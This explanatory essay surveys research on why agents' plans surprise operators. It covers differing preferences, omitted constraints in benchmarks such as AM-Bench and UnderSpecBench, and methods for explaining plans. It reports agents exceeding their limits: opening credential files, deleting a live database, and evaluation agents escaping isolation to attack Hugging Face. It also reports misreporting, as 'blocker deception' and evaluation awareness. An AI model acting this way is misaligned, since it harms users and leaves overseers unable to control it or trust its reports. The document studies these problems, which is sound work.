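If the operator did not expect an optimal plan, the method can fail without anyone noticing. For example, an operator's reward might make a route over a school playground the best one, even on their own map. The operator hasn't noticed because they had a slightly slower route along the river in mind. The agent reasons that a forbidden state cannot lie on an optimal plan, so it removes the playground from its list of possibly forbidden states and flies over it without asking.

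Mechergui and Sreedharan accept that people may not be able to identify the best plan outside the simplest cases. In an appendix, they outline a weaker assumption called the noisy rational model. The probability that a person picks a plan is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the plan's value and β represents how reliably the person picks better plans. In an invented example, an operator chooses between a 10-minute route with a value of −10 and a 12-minute route with a value of −12. The operator would pick the faster route 88% of the time at β = 1, but only 55% of the time at β = 0.1.

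With this model, the agent considers every plan the operator is likely enough to have had in mind. The playground goes back on the list of possibly forbidden states because at least one of those plans avoids it. Many harmless places go on the list too, so the agent has to ask the operator more questions. The paper reports results only for the strict version. The strict assumption seems reasonable on a small map where anyone can see the shortest route. It would be a poor fit for planning something like a rover's day, because the scientists started with no settled expectations for the agent to infer.

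### Designers' costs and forgotten defaults

An agent's preferences often come from the person who wrote its reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people tend to specify both the goal and a way of reaching it in the reward. For example, a designer might give a drone a small bonus for following shorelines because its first navigation system needed landmarks. Three versions later, the drone might navigate by satellite but still follow shorelines because the bonus remains, and nobody at the delivery company would know why.

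Differences can also arise when an agent is designed to adopt its operator's preferences but misjudges them. An experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) paired risk-seeking and risk-averse people with a robot that assumed either their actual attitude to risk or the opposite one. When the robot assumed the wrong attitude, the teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. In the simulated trials, the robot's actions were also more surprising from the person's point of view.

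Language models also have default settings, including how long they reason before they act. In *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight models steered a robot through simulated streets by choosing to move, turn or wait. Pedestrians and cars kept moving while the models reasoned. With the providers' default settings, the models reached their destination in 94.4% of runs, but they did so without a collision, hazard or traffic violation in only 0.7% of runs.

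On the busiest streets, about 84% of the collisions happened while the model was still deciding what to do. Raising the reasoning effort above the default increased the average number of collisions per run from 40.7 to 62.0 and hardly changed the share of arrivals. An operator who raised the setting to make the robot more careful would therefore have caused more collisions.

Differences in collision counts mostly reflect how long each model left the robot exposed, since response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounts for 93.4% of the variation between models. The counts therefore don't show a preference for speed over safety. The models' moves are better evidence of preference. A model called Inkling favoured long moves and rarely waited, while OpenAI's Astra both turned and waited less than Anthropic's Fable.

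These habits can change with the circumstances. When the world paused while the models were thinking, 32.7% of their actions were four-metre moves. The share fell to 15.2% when the world kept moving and the instructions encouraged shorter actions.

### Preferences learned in training

Training can give a language model preferences that nobody wrote down. Developers deliberately reward some tendencies, such as caution and politeness, but models also absorb others from the human writing they are trained on. To measure a model's preferences, researchers ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fit a ranking to its choices. The rankings are consistent and include preferences the developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. Several studies in 2026 tested whether models act on their preferences.

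In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five models rank potential donation recipients, then gave them other tasks in separate conversations. When a user wanted advice on where to donate, all five models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low. The prompt included a statement that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

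The effect mostly disappeared when the models had to answer reading questions to win money for a recipient. Two models did better for recipients they liked, by less than one percentage point, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Slama and colleagues also found no effect on harder tasks involving tools, but those tests were too small to rule out a modest one.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested the link more directly. They fitted a preference ranking for each of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used for fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Each pair of prompts differed only in that outcome. One outcome came from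 the top third of the model's ranking, such as saving a thousand people of a nationality it favoured, and the other came from the bottom third. Three language models, which were not told the outcomes, judged the texts.

Texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The judges could recognise better work when they saw it, as three other comparisons showed:

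| What changed in the prompt | Share won by the text with the change |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Added plea for a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman still found no effect when the differences in preference were bigger or when the models were allowed to reason before writing their essays. The models could have written better, because the plea for effort improved their essays from the same starting point. The researchers conclude that a coherent ranking is no evidence that a model will work towards what it ranks highly, although they did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

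A commenter on *Do LLMs have desires*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, cited another paper in which models' reports of their motivation matched their choices. The researchers replied that a model reporting how much it likes a task is arguably predicting how well it will do, whereas their study kept the task the same and changed only the outcome.

The study is good evidence that these preferences don't work as incentives, but a planning preference isn't an incentive. The drone's dislike of water affects which route it picks, not how hard it tries to deliver the package. Giving donation advice is more like picking a route, since the model has to choose one option over another, and the preferences had a strong effect on that advice.

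### Trade-offs inside a decision

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured something much closer to a plan-quality criterion. They gave each model a patient's details and had it estimate the probability of a disease and, separately, choose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers, they inferred how heavily the model's choices penalised a missed disease and a deferral, relative to a false alarm.

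For instance, suppose a missed disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral is half as bad as a false alarm (both figures are invented). The model should then rule the disease out when its probability is below 10%, defer between 10% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. If a deferral is instead the worst of the three outcomes, the model should never defer, and should diagnose the disease whenever its probability is above about 17%. Two models that assign the same probabilities could therefore make different decisions about the same patients if they weigh these outcomes differently.

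When Yamin and colleagues asked the models for their own weights, the stated weights predicted their decisions poorly. They matched between 24% and 58% of decisions, depending on the model, while choosing at random among the three options would have matched a third. The inferred weights matched 61% to 82%, but they had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions.

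Telling the models which weights to use usually shifted their decisions in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes it shifted them the wrong way. Just adding a probability to the prompt also changed the inferred weights, making the models less willing to defer. The models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which are no longer near the frontier, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

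Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in three newer open-weight models. The models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in questionnaire-style choices, but almost none in games with a partner. Still, the weights and decision habits inferred from one game helped to predict choices in the others.

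Abels and colleagues also instructed models to care only about the environment, which should have given the environment a weight of 1. The average inferred weight was 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss, but only 0.423 in one about using up a shared resource. An operator who wants to predict an agent's trade-offs should therefore watch it make similar decisions, rather than rely on what it reports or how it behaved in a different kind of task.

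*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports that agents tend to sacrifice safety when they can't reach the goal within the rules. More capable reasoning made this worse, because the models used it to justify violations.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models economic jobs such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. When the models had only a performance target and nobody asked them to break a rule, between 10.1% and 29.5% of the actions they carried out broke one. The contrast with explicit requests was sharpest for a limit on the size of an investment. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when a user explicitly asked them to, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of their actions when they had only a target for returns.

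## What do language model agents do when a constraint is left out?

An underspecified task leaves out information needed to determine what the operator wants. A language model agent given one can ask the operator, look for the answer itself, or guess. In 2026, several groups of researchers deliberately removed information from tasks to see what agents would do. The agents often guessed, and how easily an operator would notice depended on what was missing.

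### Finished work that breaks a rule

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, adapted 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and scheduling a meeting. They wrote a full version of each task and six incomplete ones, in which one of three things was either ambiguous or missing:

- the goal, meaning the result the user wants;
- the context, such as which file or data source to use;
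- the constraints, meaning limits on what the agent may open, change or do without approval.

In one task, for example, the full instruction is to report the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is to give "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal contains only the file's location.

An agent in this study is a model combined with a harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. Huang and colleagues ran every combination of five models and four harnesses three times on every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs. If an agent asked a question, nobody answered.

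A run counted as successful if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It was compliant if the agent's recorded actions broke none of the constraints in the full version, including any the agent had never seen.

| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
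| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. Of the runs that agents completed under unclear constraints, 77.5% broke an intended constraint. (By coincidence, this is also the completion rate with missing constraints, where every completed run broke one.)

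Constraints are probably the worst thing for an operator to leave out of a request, because nothing looks wrong afterwards. If the goal is missing, the operator will usually find the work unfinished and can add what was left out, but if a constraint is missing, the work is finished and may be exactly right. In one task, a DeepSeek model compiled a report on website access logs in twelve runs, across two harnesses and two versions of the task. The twelve reports were identical byte for byte, so an operator who read only the reports could not tell that the agent had broken a constraint in five of the runs. In one of those five, it had opened a debugging file that contained secrets.

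Choosing an agent because it completes more runs can mean choosing one that succeeds less often. Under ambiguous constraints, agents using the Codex harness completed 10.7 percentage points more of their runs than agents using NullClaw, but succeeded in 5.4 points fewer. Success with full instructions is also an unreliable guide to success with incomplete ones. The two OpenAI models had the highest success rates on the full versions and the lowest on average across the incomplete versions.

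### Were the agents at fault?

When constraints were missing, none of the 20 combinations of model and harness ever succeeded. Such a uniform result suggests that the failures come from the tasks, and the published example supports this.

The task is to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full version forbids the agent from opening protected profiles or validation packets, and the packet tool's description includes a warning that the tool exposes credentials and is not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the prohibition and the warning, and also tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful before it finishes. An agent that opens the packet is doing what this request suggests, but the scoring counts it as a violation.

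Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this version encourages the agent to check such material. Their instructions for writing the versions allow such encouragement but do not require it, so the 4.7% compliance rate reflects both the missing rules and, in at least some tasks, encouragement to break them. They did not measure the two effects separately.

The agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the constraints were written down. The drop in compliance when constraints were left out therefore measures how far the operator's instructions fell short of what the operator wanted, and it is weak evidence that these agents disregard rules.

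Agents regularly finished the full versions without the restricted material, so they didn't need to open it. But when nobody told them to stay away, they opened it by default almost every time. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, for example, exposed sensitive data in 0.7% of runs on the full versions and 95.0% of runs with missing constraints. In terms of the lake example, the operator put a large weight on leaving private files alone, and the agent put almost none on it. The agent was reckless in the same way as the robot that vacuums at three in the morning, but its behaviour was easier to miss.

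The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test because it keeps part of the rule. In the meeting task, the agent is told not to retrieve clearly secret material and to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. But the tool description says only that the packet is "used to complete the final submission", so the agent cannot see that it contains credentials without opening it. A careful assistant might leave the packet alone or ask about it. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, 46.6% of runs were compliant, so agents could be much more careful by default.

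### How much would questions have helped?

Agents asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when the constraints were. Since nobody replied, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what answers would have been worth. They assumed that an agent that asked would have done as well as the same model and harness did on the full version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F.

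For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the matching full runs. Runs without a question keep their actual result.

If runs in which the agent asked a question are assumed to succeed as often as the matching runs with nothing left out, the success rate with the goal missing rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, every run failed, and the agent asked a question in only 4.9% of runs. The matching runs with nothing left out succeeded 64.8% of the time, so the same adjustment raises the success rate from zero to about 3.2% (64.8% of 4.9%). Compliance rises from 4.7% to 9.4%, which still leaves a violation in about nine runs out of ten.

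Huang and colleagues conclude that clarification could recover much unfinished work while leaving most constraint violations unresolved. This is true of the questions the agents actually asked, but not of asking in general. By the same formula, agents that asked in every run would reach the full version's success rate of 76.5%.

The estimate also gives agents too much credit for asking questions. An agent that asks only about a file format is scored as though the user had replied with every missing rule. Any violation before the question is excluded as well, even though an answer cannot undo an action such as opening a credentials file.

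The rate is probably low because an agent can finish a task without being given a constraint, such as a rule about private files. If the goal were missing, the agent would soon be unable to tell what to produce. The setup may also have discouraged questions, since at least the Codex harness ran in a non-interactive mode.

How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. DeepSeek's larger model asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw but only 3.0% with OpenClaw. An operator who has learned to expect questions from a model could stop getting them after switching harnesses.

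### Missing parameters and missing targets

In two other benchmarks from 2026, agents asked for clarification at quite different rates, partly because the benchmarks removed different things. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, covering office work, code repair and software tool use. It gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew what was missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on maintaining software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks with 32 wordings each, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one.

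| Study | Models | Share of runs with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek v4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, GLM-5.3 | 4.9% to 31.8%, depending on what was unclear |
| Pu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2 | 0% to 97%, depending on model and benchmark |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini, DeepSeek v4 | 1.7% to 44.5%, depending on model and harness |

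In the study by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs on the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any during code repair. Answers helped substantially on the tool-use tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of these tasks in their original form within three attempts. With information missing, it solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could.

Being able to ask also helped on tool-use tasks that lacked a constraint, where it raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 44.9 points. This result appears to conflict with AM-Bench because the two studies mean different things by a constraint. For Pu and colleagues, it is typically a parameter the agent needs, such as a budget for a flight or the measure that defines a "top" customer. An agent can't pick a reasonable flight without settling on some price, so it notices that the budget is missing while it works.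 In AM-Bench, by contrast, an agent can schedule a meeting without ever considering whether it may read the credentials file.

Pu and colleagues also discard versions in which the shortened request amounts to a valid new task. For example, removing the age limit from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users", which agents would carry out without difficulty even though it is the wrong request. Discarding these versions makes sense for a benchmark about noticing missing information, but it removes many of the cases in which leaving out a limit does the most damage. A high rate of asking in LHAW is therefore weak evidence that an agent will ask when an operator has forgotten to mention a rule.

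The system prompt's description of the user also affects how often an agent asks questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt said that the user was in a live session waiting to answer. It asked 124 when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the executive, so an operator who asks an agent not to interrupt should expect some wrong guesses.

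In UnderSpecBench, agents mostly guessed the target when a request left it unclear. In runs where they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time if the request identified the target exactly, but 8.6% of the time if it used the vaguest wording, such as "the old one" where several items would fit. The share in which they changed the wrong item rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Ji and colleagues report that agents inferred a plausible item from what they saw around them and acted on it without checking.

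Vague wording about the action did less harm, since agents could often infer the intended action when there was only one possible target. Naming the exact file, branch or server is an easy precaution for operators.

The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An operator would probably expect more caution with a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues note that this comparison is weaker than the four-level comparison for targets because it has only two levels, but all five agents showed similarly little difference.

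When the five agents acted, they went beyond the intended target or scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. The range is 27.0% to 46.3% if runs in which the agent stopped or asked are included. Each task has only one approved action, so the scoring may count some defensible choices as errors. The models were also small or are now somewhat dated, and the agents had permission to act without confirmation.

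When agents didn't act, they almost never refused outright. Instead, they asked a question or stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5% in the OpenCode harness, where it more often stopped without a clear question. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option by offering a tool for it.

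### When the answer is already there

An agent doesn't always need to ask the user about a missing constraint. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing, and the agent will buy those too if it places the order without checking the cart. If it does check, it can reasonably infer that the user wants only the items on the checklist.

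In 11 of 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini in a set of simulated everyday apps, the agent had never looked up a fact it needed. In 10, it had seen the fact and then acted against it. In household tasks described in text, the corresponding figures were 8 and 20 out of 30. The completion rate on the harder app tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6% when the agent was prompted to explore first and a second agent checked each action before it changed anything and looked up missing facts. These checks would help with the cart, but they can't recover a rule that only the operator knows.

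### Preferences that do not settle the choice

An operator may also state preferences that are accurate but don't determine what the agent should do. Suppose the operator of a delivery drone ranks package A above B and B above C, and the drone can carry either A alone or B and C together. The ranking doesn't settle which load is better, because it doesn't specify how much more A matters than B or C.

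In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models notice when the preferences they are given don't settle a question. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model ranked preferences and asked questions, only some of which the preferences answered. The models did much worse on the questions the preferences didn't answer, and in several settings they almost never recognised that these were unanswerable.

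On questions like the one about the packages, all four models nearly always chose the set with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained one item and the alternative contained twenty. They were applying the strict priority rule, although the person had never asked for it, and they stated this assumption in only a few answers. Hosseini and colleagues also tried counting an answer as correct if the model stated its assumption, but the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions hardly changed.

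Some errors went the other way. When a user had compared only some pairs of items, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model tended to declare that two items could not be compared, even though a chain of stated comparisons linked them. Offering "not enough information" as an option made Gemini better at spotting unanswerable questions, but it led Claude to choose that option for some answerable ones as well.

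Telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably stop them. Letting them write and run code didn't help with unanswerable comparisons either, because they built the assumption into the program. An operator who read such a program would see a definite rule and might reasonably believe it came from their own instructions.

The models only answered questions about preferences and took no actions. The result is still relevant to agents, because an agent has to fill the same gaps with assumptions before it can rank its plans. If it doesn't tell the operator what it assumed, the operator finds out only from a surprising plan, if at all.

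### Incidents outside the benchmarks

Ji and colleagues recount an incident at PocketOS, which supplied software to car-rental businesses. In 2026 a coding agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. This disrupted the rental businesses. The user had meant the task to stay within staging, and probably thought that this ruled out any change to live data.

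Ji and colleagues blame an instruction that did not enforce this limit. Their account is second-hand, and wording can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also had access that a staging task shouldn't need. Restricting the agent's permissions would have made the limit a hard constraint, whatever the agent inferred from the request. Asking a person to approve each action is weaker protection than it sounds, since Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of requests.

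In a second incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This makes the incident a poor example of an innocent gap in the instructions, but it shows that an operator's belief that a step is impossible can be as unreliable as the belief that it is obviously forbidden.

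### What developers measure before release

Developers report some of their own tests of such behaviour in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model respects warnings and restrictions, deceives users about its coding work, and behaves properly in realistic work environments. In browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or causing data loss.

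The Hugging Face break-in also prompted a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the intended scope. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 0% on the test with an authorised target is a large improvement on one of the models in AM-Bench. But the test measures whether a model stays within a limit that someone has set, and the AM-Bench agents were already good at that when the limits were in writing. It doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would do if nobody had mentioned the limit. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

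In November 2026, OpenAI released two successors to GPT-6 Astra, called GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most other alignment tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. This makes the test scores harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may be more careful in it than it is at work.

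In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Suppose an operator asks for a summary of this month's sales, but the file is missing and the agent uses last month's without saying so. The operator gets a finished summary and has no reason to ask questions, much like the operators in AM-Bench whose agents had opened private files along the way. OpenAI reports that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so how much an operator hears about obstacles depends partly on the harness, as does the number of questions the agent asks.

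## How can a difference in preferences be told from a difference in knowledge or goals?

An operator who notices an unexpected plan has to find out what caused it, because each cause has a different remedy. If a fire kept the drone away from the lake, the operator only needs to hear about the fire. If the drone puts too much weight on avoiding water, someone may want to lower that weight. If it took on a goal of its own, the operator may want to limit which goals it can adopt.

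### One detour, several causes

Dannenhauer and colleagues give two more variants of the delivery drone example. In one, the operator knows that the drone avoids water and expects it to fly around the lake. At the water's edge, the drone meets a large fire that the operator cannot see, so it flies around the lake clockwise instead. After the delivery, it has less fuel than expected and can only get home by flying across the water.

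The drone's goal and preference stayed the same throughout, but on a map its flight could look like disobedience or a change of goal. An observer might reasonably think the drone had picked up a second package where it met the fire and delivered it near the top of the lake. When the operator asks about the return flight, the drone replies that it was low on fuel and that its desire to get home outweighed its preference for avoiding water.

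In the other variant, the drone sees a serious car crash on its way to the dropoff point. It abandons or suspends the delivery to airlift the driver to a hospital, then flies home because it has too little fuel left to deliver the package. This time, when the operator asks whether it was pursuing another goal, the answer is yes.

An operator who sees only that the drone has left its expected course can't tell whether it is avoiding water, avoiding a fire or heading for a crash. Dannenhauer and colleagues add that operators who know an agent can change its goals may be more likely to blame a change of goal for anything unexpected. The same difficulty affects language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that different assumptions about what a model believes can predict the same behaviour, and that researchers are often unsure of both a model's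 beliefs and its goals.

### Swapping one input at a time

If a planner takes information and preferences as separate inputs, the operator can rerun it twice, first with the operator's information and the agent's preferences, then with the agent's information and the operator's preferences. If only the first run produces the plan the operator expected, the surprise came from a difference in knowledge. If only the second does, it came from a difference in preferences.

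The table applies this to the lake, using the same invented figures as before. The direct route takes 20 minutes, 6 of them over water, and the detour takes 26. The operator puts no weight on water (w = 0), knows of no fire or wind, and expects the drone to take the direct route. In every row, the drone took the detour.

| The drone's situation | Operator's information, drone's preferences | Drone's information, operator's preferences |
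|---|---|---|
| w = 2, nothing unusual | Detour (direct costs 32) | Direct (20) |
| w = 0, fire on the direct route | Direct (20) | Detour (direct is blocked) |
| w = 2, fire on the direct route | Detour (direct costs 32) | Detour (direct is blocked) |
| w = 0.7, headwind on the direct route | Direct (24.2) | Direct (22) |

When w = 2 and there is a fire, either is enough to cause the detour, so neither swap alone restores the direct route. An operator who removed only the fire would still see the detour, and might wrongly conclude that the fire would not have affected a drone with other preferences.

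The headwind adds 2 minutes to the part of the direct route over land. Neither the wind nor the drone's mild preference for avoiding water is enough to cause the detour alone, but together they raise the direct route's total to 22 + 0.7 × 6 = 26.2, just above the detour's 26. Either swap would restore the direct route and prevent the surprise, so there is no point in arguing about which was the real cause. An operator who tried only one swap would blame whichever input they changed, so the test needs both runs.

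Goals can be a third input. The drone's behaviour in the car crash example then has a combined cause, as it does in the headwind example. The drone would have delivered the package if it had not seen the crash, and it would have flown past the crash if its designers had not programmed it to protect human life. An operator who had seen the crash might have ordered the same rescue.

### What the test requires

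The operator needs a planner they can rerun, a record of what the agent knew when it chose its plan, and preferences stored separately from goals and information. An agent is harder to test if it plans with a single reward function that combines its goal and preferences.

The test also requires the operator's own information and preferences, which an agent running it would often have to guess. Suppose the drone with w = 0.7 in the headwind assumes that its operator doesn't mind water at all. Either swap then restores the direct route, so the drone reports that its dislike of water was part of the cause. But suppose the operator's w is really 0.9, meaning they dislike water more than the drone does. They expected the direct route only because they didn't know about the wind, without which that route comes to 25.4 and the detour to 26. With the wind, the direct route comes to 27.4, so they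 would have chosen the detour too. The surprise came entirely from the difference in knowledge.

Language models don't store their preferences as weights that an operator can swap. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a model's beliefs and preferences separately. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers on its internal activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and inferred how much it valued each state from its moves. They could then calculate the belief-action gap, which is how much value each move gave up compared with the best move under the same beliefs and values.

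Over 3,194 moves, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though the model's position became harder to read from its activations. A clearer picture of the grid therefore did not seem to be the reason its moves improved. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and tried to go that way anyway. A false belief can't explain this, and an odd preference probably doesn't. An agent may fail to act on what it knows and prefers, and the substitution test does not allow for this.

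The estimates of value are rough. They predicted 45.2% of the model's moves in new states after reasoning, but only 29.2% before it. Choosing among the four directions at random would predict 25%. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

In another of their experiments, they combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move that belonged to the prompt. An operator who reruns a language model with a changed fact in the prompt should therefore also remove the old reasoning, which may otherwise lead the model to repeat its earlier choice.

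### The smallest correction that explains a plan

The substitution test identifies the kind of difference but not the particular fact or preference that the operator needs to hear about. Model reconciliation, which *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* introduced in 2017, searches for it. The method starts with the agent's model of the task, the operator's model of the agent, and a plan that is optimal in the agent's model but not in the operator's. An explanation is a set of changes to the operator's model, and it is complete if the plan π is optimal in the updated model M:

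C(π, M) = the lowest cost of any plan in M.

To find the smallest complete explanation, a program breaks both models into single statements, such as "this action requires that condition" or "this action costs 3". It starts from the operator's model and adds or removes one statement at a time, and each change must bring that model closer to the agent's. It tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones and stops at the first model in which the agent's plan is optimal.

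The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off, and wonders why it tucks its arm first. Telling them only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan.

That explanation can stop working. If the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, they will expect an additional step and find the same plan puzzling again. The paper therefore distinguishes several kinds of explanation:

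| Kind | What the agent tells the operator | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | Can be very long |
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | Can miss the difference that matters |
| Minimally complete | The fewest changes that make the plan optimal | Later corrections can undo it |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest changes that keep it optimal whatever other differences the operator learns of | Often slow to compute |

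In tests on standard planning problems, short explanations were often enough. When the models had ten differences, the minimally complete explanation included one to three of them. But the program has to find an optimal plan for every model it considers, and the number of models grows exponentially with the number of differences. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

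A minimal explanation can also leave a preference gap hidden. For example, suppose the drone has w = 2 and there is a fire on the direct route. Telling the operator about either the fire or the weight on water makes the detour optimal in the operator's model. Each is a single change, so the search may return either. Requiring a monotonic explanation doesn't solve this, because learning the other fact would not invalidate the first explanation. If the drone mentions only the fire, the operator will expect a direct flight once the fire is out and be surprised again, even though the explanation was true and complete by the method's definition.

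### Tests with people

A 2018 follow-up study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot works inside a damaged building where rubble blocks some of the paths, while a commander outside has a map from before the disaster.

In the first experiment, participants played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on their teammate's map. Twelve participants had to show only that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference. Another ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the cost of their plan with the alternatives, and a difference in preferences would show up in that comparison.

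In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. They saw the robot's plan for each of 12 maps and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for requesting an explanation, so they had reason to ask only when unsure. Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly, and most said their trust in the robot had increased.

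They also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the plan was already optimal on their own map. The study attributes this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. The method assumes that people can do this reliably, which Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge isn't necessarily true.

A robot can avoid having to explain itself by doing what the commander expects, but this raised the cost of its plans. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while plans that were optimal on the commander's map had a cost of 16 and needed no corrections.

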